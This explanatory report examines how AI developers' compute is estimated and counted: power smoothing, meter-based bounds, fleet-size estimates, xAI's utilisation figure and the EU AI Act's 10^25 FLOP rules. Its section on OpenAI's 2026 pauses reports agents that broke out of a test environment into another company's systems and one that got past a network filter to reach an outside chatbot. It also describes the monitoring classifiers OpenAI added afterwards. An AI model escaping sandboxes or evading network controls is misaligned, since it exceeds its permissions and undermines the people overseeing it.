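*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes another software tool for smoothing power swings. The tool draws up to 800 watts, and on a large training cluster it completely removed the power pulses caused by training.

Nvidia has built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip holds the minimum after its work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power raised total energy use by 10.5%.

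That figure can be used to estimate roughly how much of the time the chips spend waiting. If the chips in the simulated job switched only between full power and a fifth of it, they would have to spend about 13% of the time at low power for the 90% minimum to add 10.5% to the job's electricity use. After smoothing, 9.5% of the job's electricity is used to keep power from falling below that minimum.

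Storage wastes much less energy. Batteries or capacitors in each rack charge while the chips exchange data and discharge while they calculate, which can also lower peak power. But storage can cover these short pulses more easily than the start and end of a job, when power rises or falls by the full amount and the storage would have to be very large. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular pulses and the chips' own controls for the start, the end and any moment when the storage runs out.

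The grid meter shows the training job's average power if the site uses storage, but what looks like constant heavy use if it runs dummy calculations. The two methods also affect the usual measures of chip activity differently.

| Measure | Effect of a program like Firefly |
|---|---|
| Busy share | Rises towards 100%, because a program is always running |
| Counter of matrix operations on the chip | Rises, because the multiplications are real |
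| MFU | Falls slightly, because training slows down and the extra operations don't count |
| PUE | Stays the same, or improves if the overhead grows more slowly than the IT power |

The extra operations don't change training compute calculated from parameters and tokens, because training the model doesn't require them. An auditor who read only the counters could mistake them for training, so the operator would have to record when the smoother ran and how many operations it performed.

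### Nvidia's claim that 60% of power does AI work

In October 2026, news outlets reported another figure for wasted electricity. The TechRadar article *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) also said that failures and restarts take 10% "of every watt used". The numbers came from Nvidia, which had presented them in May to the board of ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas. Its slides, *Increasing Compute Density, Agentic and Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2026), trace 1,000 megawatts from the grid down to the 600 that produce "AI output". Nvidia has described the losses in different ways.

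| Version | Cooling and power supply | Racks | Failures and restarts | Left for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for ERCOT, May 2026 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% to 70% |
| Speech by an Nvidia executive, October 2026 | 20% | 10% together with failures | 10% together with racks | At most 70% |
| Undated Nvidia blog post | Included, no figure | Included, no figure | Not mentioned | About 60% |

Rod Evans, a vice-president at Nvidia, gave the speech at an event held by Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment. According to Infobae's *Nvidia afirma que la IA consume solo el 70% de energía* (2026), he said that badly configured racks, failures and restarts together took 10%. He put the total inefficiency at 30%, rising to 40% in some cases. The headline's 10% for failures alone therefore matches the slides but not the speech.

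Nvidia does not explain in any of the three versions how it arrived at the numbers. They are round, and the slides apply them to a generic one-gigawatt site. The facility loss of 20% means a PUE of 1.25, which may be realistic for many sites. At Google's PUE of 1.09, the loss would be about 8%.

Some or all of the loss in the racks may be power that an operator reserves but never draws. The slides list "stranded power" and equipment sized for failures and extremes as problems, and Evans complained that a company contracts for 100 megawatts and with luck can use 93. Unused reserved power limits the number of chips an operator can install, but it doesn't appear on the electricity bill. If the 10% includes such power, it is wrong to call the 10% a share of the power a data centre uses.

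The failure figure is high for a well-run training cluster. In the slides, failures reduce 700 megawatts to 600, so they take away 14% of the power that remains at that stage. Meta's Llama run lost less than 10% of its time. Under the assumptions that gave a 10% loss in the earlier calculation, about 3.7% of the time went into work that failures later erased, and 6.3% into checkpoints and restarts. If the chips drew full power during the erased work and a fifth of full power while they waited, these losses used about 5% of their electricity. Later jobs at Meta and ByteDance lost even less time. A run with many restarts could waste more, like the one in *Beam Model Technical Report*, which had a goodput of 77%. A 14% loss is therefore possible but unlikely to be typical of the largest developers.

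Nvidia has an obvious reason to emphasise the losses. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* uses the 60% figure to introduce DSX MaxLPS, software that moves power between chips and racks. Nvidia says the software lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power, and it also sells the GPUs.

Even if the 60% were accurate, it would not be a utilisation rate, and multiplying a fleet's peak speed by it would overstate the fleet's output. The electricity left for AI still supplies inference chips that are idle between requests and training chips that run at 40% of peak speed.

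### What grid companies and regulators ask for

Grid companies in the United States are beginning to collect better data on AI data centres to keep the grid stable. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) concludes that existing standards are inadequate for loads this large and variable. NERC urges policymakers to review the rules requiring large customers to give grid companies operational data.

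In May 2026 NERC followed with an alert to the companies that plan and run the grid. According to NERC (2026), most of them lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, a category that includes AI training. *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, summarises the seven actions NERC calls essential, including listing the technical data that grid planners need to model these sites. The companies had until 3 August 2026 to answer 33 questions about the actions, but they face no penalty for not taking those actions.

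Planners want data on a site's electrical behaviour, such as how it reacts when the voltage drops. They can model that without knowing whether the chips are training a model, serving users or multiplying matrices for no purpose.

In Missouri, an expert for the state's consumer advocate proposed a more public form of reporting. Large customers of the utility Evergy would report their PUE, their water use per unit of computing energy, and the distortion they cause in the grid's voltage and current, and Evergy would publish the results every year. Eubanks, testifying for the regulator's staff, supported annual reports in principle but wanted the parties to work out the content together. She warned that PUE and the water figure could mislead without clear rules for collecting the data. None of the proposed measures would have shown how much the chips were used.

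Evergy now requires high-speed devices at large customers' sites to measure distortion and other effects on the grid. If these devices also record power many times a second, they could provide more revealing data by showing the pulses of a training run, unless the operator smooths the pulses first.

### What a meter can bound

An electricity meter can establish an upper limit on the operations a site performed, because every operation takes some energy:

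operations ≤ IT energy × most operations possible per unit of energy

In the invented fleet, each H100 and its share of the server together have a nameplate power of 1 kilowatt. At the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that gives 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. The fleet's computing equipment draws 54 megawatts, so it uses 38.9 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days.

| Information used | FLOP in 30 days, 16-bit |
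|---|---|
| Upper limit from 90,000 installed chips | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Upper limit from the electricity | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Surviving training work, at an MFU of 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The limit based on the electricity reading is 40% lower than the one based on a count of the chips, but it is still three times the training work that the developer keeps. The limit doubles if the chips might have calculated at 8 bits.

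The limit's accuracy depends on the assumed number of operations per kilowatt-hour. Chips often do more work per unit of energy when they run below full speed, so a limit calculated from nameplate power and peak speed can be too low. If slower operation raised efficiency by 20%, the limit in the table would rise to 1.7 × 10^26. An inspector would need a safe value for operations per kilowatt-hour, based on the most efficient chip on the site at its most efficient setting.

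The meter also has to measure all the electricity a site uses. A site like Colossus has its own gas turbines, so readings from the grid connection alone could be far too low. If a developer divides a training run among several sites, the inspector has to add up the limits for all of them.

The method can show that a small site did not reach a threshold. At the H100's 8-bit peak and 1 kilowatt per chip, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.4 million kilowatt-hours. A site whose computing equipment draws 1 megawatt would need 58 days of uninterrupted operation at peak speed to reach that total, and one that draws 10 megawatts would need the same time to reach 10^26. More efficient chips shorten these times. At a site of several hundred megawatts, the upper limit passes both thresholds within days, so it is of almost no use to a regulator.

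There is no equivalent lower limit, because chips can draw full power for a month without making progress on a model if they are running Firefly's multiplications or repeating work that failures keep erasing. A monthly total also doesn't distinguish one large training run from hundreds of small ones, or training from inference.

Researchers have proposed power monitoring as a way to verify international agreements, and an inspector with a fast meter might recognise training by its regular pulses in power use. But the methods that protect the grid remove those pulses, even if the operator isn't trying to hide a training run. The inspector would then need power readings taken between the batteries and the chips, and records of which jobs ran on the chips and when the dummy calculations were switched on.

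## OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI: fleet size is not compute used

An electricity meter covers one site, but the largest developers use chips at many sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Outsiders therefore estimate a developer's fleet size from what companies disclose about power, spending and chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains one such method and gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025.

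| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
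| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its Colossus sites |

SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. The intervals overlap so much that the true order of the first four could be different.

Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer can run work on it, even if the chip is sometimes idle. It notes, "We do not model actual utilization rates." The estimates therefore measure how much computing a developer could do.

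### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes a 90% chance that it refers to IT power, the more common measure in the industry, rather than the power of whole buildings. If it referred to whole buildings, the fleet would come to just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. After also allowing for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's total, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

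Epoch AI next estimates the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips stay in the fleet for years and that each year's additions resemble Nvidia's sales about three months earlier. It splits the added power among the chip generations in the same proportions. It then divides each part by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, and converts the chip counts to H100e.

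| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 watts | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,210 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A megawatt of GB200s has 76% more peak speed than a megawatt of H100s, so a wrong guess about the mix makes the result wrong even if the power figure is right. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. That mix gives 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for the whole fleet. The published median of 1.74 million is lower, probably because the model also includes older A100s, which do about half as much arithmetic per watt as H100s.

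The fleet's combined 16-bit peak is about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If OpenAI had trained a single model on all of it at an MFU of 40%, training would have passed 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. A developer would not use its whole fleet this way, because it also needs chips for research and for serving users.

### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI checks the result with a second model based on spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the price of a chip-hour.

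The spending model gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power. This agreement is reassuring because the two models share few inputs. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at specific dates, while a yearly spending total has to be converted into a rate on 31 December.

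For Anthropic at the end of 2024, nobody has published a power figure, so spending is the main evidence. The Information reported $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $4 billion a year when 2024 ended. Epoch AI thinks more of the growth came later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion. It assumes that one H100e cost $1.95 an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

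$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100e

The full model, which varies all the inputs, has a median of 209,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 145,000 to 298,000. The rental price alone accounts for much of this range. At $1.50 an hour the same money would rent 272,000 H100e, and at $2.50 only 163,000. The estimate covers all the chips Anthropic held, including idle ones.

The estimate for the end of 2025 is based on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI uses a wider error range for this estimate because OpenAI has an interest in how investors see its rival. Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which seems to conflict with the memo. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because much of its fleet consists of Amazon's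 Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

### Chips that a company owns but cannot use yet

Google and Meta buy their own chips, so Epoch AI starts from chip sales. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, but the chip may spend months in storage, in transit or in an unfinished data center. Epoch AI assumes this delay lasts between half a quarter and two quarters.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
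| Owned, end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e | 2.31 million H100e |
| Share in operation | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| In operation | 3.42 million H100e | 1.72 million H100e |
| AI lab's share of these | 46% | 52% |

The share of each fleet in operation depends on the assumed delay and the fleet's growth rate. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 to 4.98 million H100e during 2025, about 38% per quarter. With a delay of one quarter, the chips in operation at the end of the year are those Google owned three months earlier, or 72% of its fleet (1 ÷ 1.38). If Google stopped buying chips, the share would rise to 100% within months.

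Epoch AI acknowledges that evidence for the delay is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, once reported about three months between a chip's delivery and its first income, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months. Google's gap of about 1.5 million H100e, almost as large as DeepMind's entire estimated fleet, therefore rests on a plausible assumption rather than a count of uninstalled chips.

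The share of a company's compute that goes to its AI lab is even more uncertain. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. Epoch AI calls its 2025 estimate for Meta "vibe-sy" and its 2024 estimate for Google "a fairly unprincipled guess".

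### Who counts the chips in a partner's cloud

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run them on chips in their own data centres. It is debatable whether those chips belong in the developer's fleet. Under at least some contracts they earn the developer money, but the developer may not be able to use them for research instead.

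The two companies account for this work differently, and Epoch AI follows each company's accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue, so the estimate for Anthropic includes them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. It booked only its 20% share of the revenue, and since April 2026 it has received no share. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figure probably excludes these chips.

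Whether partners' chips are counted affects the comparison between the companies. The published medians make OpenAI's fleet 46% larger than Anthropic's. Microsoft's chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, while partners' chips already make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's. If all these chips are counted, OpenAI could have as many as 2.18 million H100e, 83% more than Anthropic. Excluding them lowers Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million and leaves OpenAI's fleet 62% larger.

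For a regulator, control probably matters more than revenue. A developer that cannot reassign a partner's chips cannot train a model on them either.

### Research, training runs and customers

According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025, or roughly $8 billion, went to research and development. Epoch AI equates this with about 900,000 H100e. Most of the other half would have gone to inference for users.

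Leaked accounts reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. If all the money paid to Microsoft bought computing, research took 65% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill instead of half. The cost of revenue, probably mostly inference, was $7.5 billion.

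Neither source separates the final training run of a released model from experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of training data. A run of 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 40% takes about 70 million H100 hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour, or less than 2% of $8 billion. OpenAI's largest runs may have been several times that size, but a regulator who looked only at final runs could still miss most of the research compute.

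OpenAI expected its compute bill for 2026 to come to $50 billion, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. No public prospectus shows how OpenAI divides that sum. The company filed confidentially for a listing and has postponed it to 2027, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

Anthropic published its own prospectus in October 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to break down the company's spending on compute and infrastructure.

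| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last row includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is inference, so 66% is not the share of compute used for training. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split. It also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so the low share for serving customers may partly reflect how much compute Anthropic could spare.

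Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an older theoretical paper, predicts that training and inference should use similar amounts of compute, because training a model for longer can often reduce the compute needed to run it. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it reach the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, the total falls from 101 units to 20.

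More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide inference compute by 10^α. Total cost is lowest when a small shift adds as much to the training bill as it takes off the inference bill, which happens when β × training = α × inference. This gives:

training's share of the total = α / (α + β)

With α = β the split is even, and with α = 2 and β = 1 training gets two thirds of the compute. One side would get ten times as much as the other only if the tradeoff were very lopsided. The argument assumes that the developer can predict demand, and it covers training a model but not the experiments beforehand. Anthropic's figures are consistent with the argument but don't test it.

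### The 11% figure for xAI

In spring 2026, news outlets reported that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' computing capacity. The number comes from an internal memo that Business Insider reported on first. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites one person who saw the data and put xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at around 11% in the weeks before the article. The company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Later articles repeat the figure without a second source.

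A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%. That makes 40% closer to a ceiling than an average. However, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a blog post summarising the article, calls 40% typical of other labs. *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* (Mujtaba) gives 43% to 46% for the fleets of Meta and Google. But 43% is also the MFU that Meta reported in 2024 for one configuration of its Llama run on 8,192 chips. If that is where the number comes from, it measures one training job at its steady speed, not the use of Meta's whole fleet.

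The memo's 11% may be an average over all of xAI's chips, including idle ones. The Information attributes low utilisation to researchers using chips in bursts, then pausing to study the results. These pauses lower a fleet's average but don't affect the MFU of a job while it runs. If xAI's jobs ran at 30% of peak and occupied its chips 37% of the time, the average would be 11%.

The kind of work also affects MFU. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum, suspected that readers were confusing the utilisation of a fleet with MFU, and added that a low figure would be unsurprising if xAI was doing a lot of reinforcement learning. The comment is weak evidence about xAI, but its technical point is sound, because reinforcement learning rollouts consist largely of decoding, and DeepSeek's decoding nodes reached only 14% of their 16-bit peak. The number precision behind the memo's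 11% is also unknown. If the memo used the 8-bit peak, 11% would equal 22% of the 16-bit peak, about the same as the 21% in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

The true share of useful work could also be lower than 11%. According to ypyl, some teams reportedly reran completed tests to make their usage look better. These reruns raise the busy share, and may raise MFU depending on how xAI counts it, without producing useful work.

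The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* concludes from the 11% figure that the other 89% of the computing power was wasted. By the same reasoning, Meta would have wasted 59% of its chips during the Llama run, even while training was going well. The article also applies the figure to Colossus 1, a site with about 220,000 GPUs, although The Information links it to all 500,000 of the company's GPUs.

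The summaries by ypyl and the Croatian technology site Bug.hr (*SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*) mention no reply from xAI. Without a reply or the memo itself, the 11% is reasonable evidence that xAI's fleet delivered a small part of its peak in early 2026, but poor evidence that xAI's training runs were only about a quarter as efficient as those of its rivals.

### Colossus 1 gets a new tenant

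In June 2026, Bloomberg reported technical problems that could explain part of the low figure. According to the summary of its account in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1, in Memphis, with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Messages between the sites took too long, the network equipment was ageing, and the sites had different generations of chips. Bug.hr adds that faster chips had to wait for slower ones, so the combined cluster ran closer to the speed of its slowest hardware.

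The mix of chips cannot explain the 11% on its own. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, counts roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, according to Tom's Hardware. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed. If every GB200 slowed to that speed, the site would lose 12% of its peak, and an MFU of 40% would fall to 35%. Even if xAI also connected all 220,000 Blackwell chips that Epoch AI counts at Colossus 2 by April 2026, and they slowed down just as much, the MFU would still be 22%. A developer can also reduce this loss by giving faster chips more data. Waiting for the network, gaps between experiments and a large share of rollouts would have to account for the rest.

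In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic wanted the chips mainly to relax usage limits for its customers. Different servers can answer different users independently, so mixed chips and slow links between sites harm inference much less than they harm a large training run.

SpaceX also needed the site less than before. Bug.hr reports that monthly downloads of the app for Grok, xAI's model, fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, although a controversy had inflated the January figure. Constantin writes that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not get the site to work for its own models, rather than because it had surplus capacity. Both explanations could be true, since a company with weak demand has little reason to repair a difficult cluster.

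The lease also shows how estimates based on spending can go wrong. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for 2024, $15 billion a year would rent 878,000 H100e. Colossus 1 has only about 280,000, and the leased share of Colossus 2 is unlikely to make up the difference. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic pays the same rate, its $1.25 billion a month covers about 380,000 H100e. An analyst who applied 2024 prices to 2026 spending would overestimate Anthropic's new capacity by a factor of more than two.

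The deal has since grown. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the payments to SpaceXAI will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which both companies expect in December 2026. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A cancellation could shift more than a quarter of a million H100e from one developer's fleet to another's without any chips being physically moved.

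### The same cluster on either side of 10^26

American rules use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for training compute. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At each chip's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the cluster could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

| MFU | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 |
| 13% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 90 |
| 11% | 8.5 × 10^25 | 106 |

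All three rows have the same chips, the same rental bill and the same place for the developer in a ranking of fleets. Someone who knows only the cluster's size and assumes the usual 40% would conclude that the model is far above the threshold, but at 11% it stays below.

A regulator could not simply put the reported 11% into this formula. If the figure is relative to the 8-bit peak, the run used 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and crosses the threshold after all. If it is a fleet average, a particular run may have had a much higher MFU.

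### What a pause does to a fleet

OpenAI interrupted some of its training in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early signs also indicated that Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as writing that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

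A pause like this does not change any estimate of fleet size. It also saves little money, because OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts. For every 100,000 H100s that stand idle for two weeks, a developer still pays for 33.6 million chip-hours, or about $67 million at $2 an hour, and loses about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training at an MFU of 40%. Anthropic would be in a similar position. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that spending was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use.

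A developer therefore has a strong reason to give the chips other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes what continued and what stopped. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. (OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*.)

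The restrictions also covered work other than training. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later let individual jobs resume after checking them. In August, many jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research leader, on the company's willingness to meet higher safety standards even when this affects the pace of development.

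OpenAI said which types of work it paused, but the coverage gives no figures for the chips affected. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety, which could mean staff, chips or both. Some chips may have moved to smaller runs or to serving users, as DeepSeek's do every night, and others may have stood idle.

OpenAI's automated classifiers now check its models' activity as they generate each token, and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the only number it gave. At that rate, monitoring 30,000 chips that generate rollouts would take the equivalent of another 6,000 chips. In a fleet that cannot grow quickly, those 6,000 have to come from other work. They would look busy without helping to train the model, like chips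 running dummy calculations.

In September, OpenAI imposed a broader pause. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause as described did not cover older models, or answers that the newest ones give without tools, so chips from the paused jobs could still have served users. How many did depends on how much demand there was for them and whether OpenAI's research clusters could handle public traffic.

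## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and its counting rules

OpenAI's pauses left its fleet the same size but reduced the number of operations going into its newest models. The European Union's main threshold for AI models is based on that number. Article 51 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

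The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, which it enforces through its AI Office. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It had proposed 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

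Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt them from these extra duties.

### When a developer must notify the Commission

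A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers reserve chips well before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate of the total before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking compute, even after release, in case the total turns out higher.

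If developers had to give notice only after crossing the threshold, notices would come late. The 50,000 training chips in the hypothetical fleet would pass 10^25 FLOP after about a week and reach about 3 × 10^25 two weeks later. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will exceed the threshold. They recommend an early notice when the developer allocates the chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

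The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption.

A developer may have a better chance if its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise over time, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. In late 2026, a developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have a good case.

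### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can request information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

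The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned safety, security and external evaluations, and that others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of their training data. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions an inquiry into how a developer counted its compute.

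The 10^25 threshold appears not to have changed between the Act's adoption and December 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The summaries in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* cover new prohibitions and later deadlines for high-risk systems, but no change to the threshold. The Commission can also adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

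The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025. Mondaq gives 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake rather than the date of a new version.

### What goes into the count

According to a recital of the Act (an explanatory paragraph before its articles), cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Because training methods change quickly, the European Commission adds a general rule instead of a complete list. Developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters.

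The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning data produced by an AI model, counts if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes data that the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges several trained models into one has to add up the compute that went into each.

The Commission lets developers leave out:

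- recomputation
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, if they helped only through what staff learned from them
- the training of a teacher model, a model that another model learns to imitate (a method called distillation)
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade rollouts
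- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The Commission does not limit the exception for public data to data generated by someone else, so a company could apparently use 10^24 FLOP to generate data, publish the result and leave that compute out of its count. The Commission justifies the exception by noting that synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

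### One run counted by both methods

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 H100s for 70 days. The Commission's architecture-based approach, which estimates compute from parameters and tokens, gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. By this estimate, the run is 10% below the threshold and the developer would not have to notify the Commission.

Under the hardware-based approach, the developer starts with the 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP the chips could have performed in 70 days at their 16-bit peak, then multiplies by the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The Commission doesn't define this term, and developers use it for several measurements. The table assumes an MFU of 41% while training is under way. As in the earlier estimate for Llama, 3.7% of the time goes to work that failures erase and 6.3% to checkpoints and restarts.

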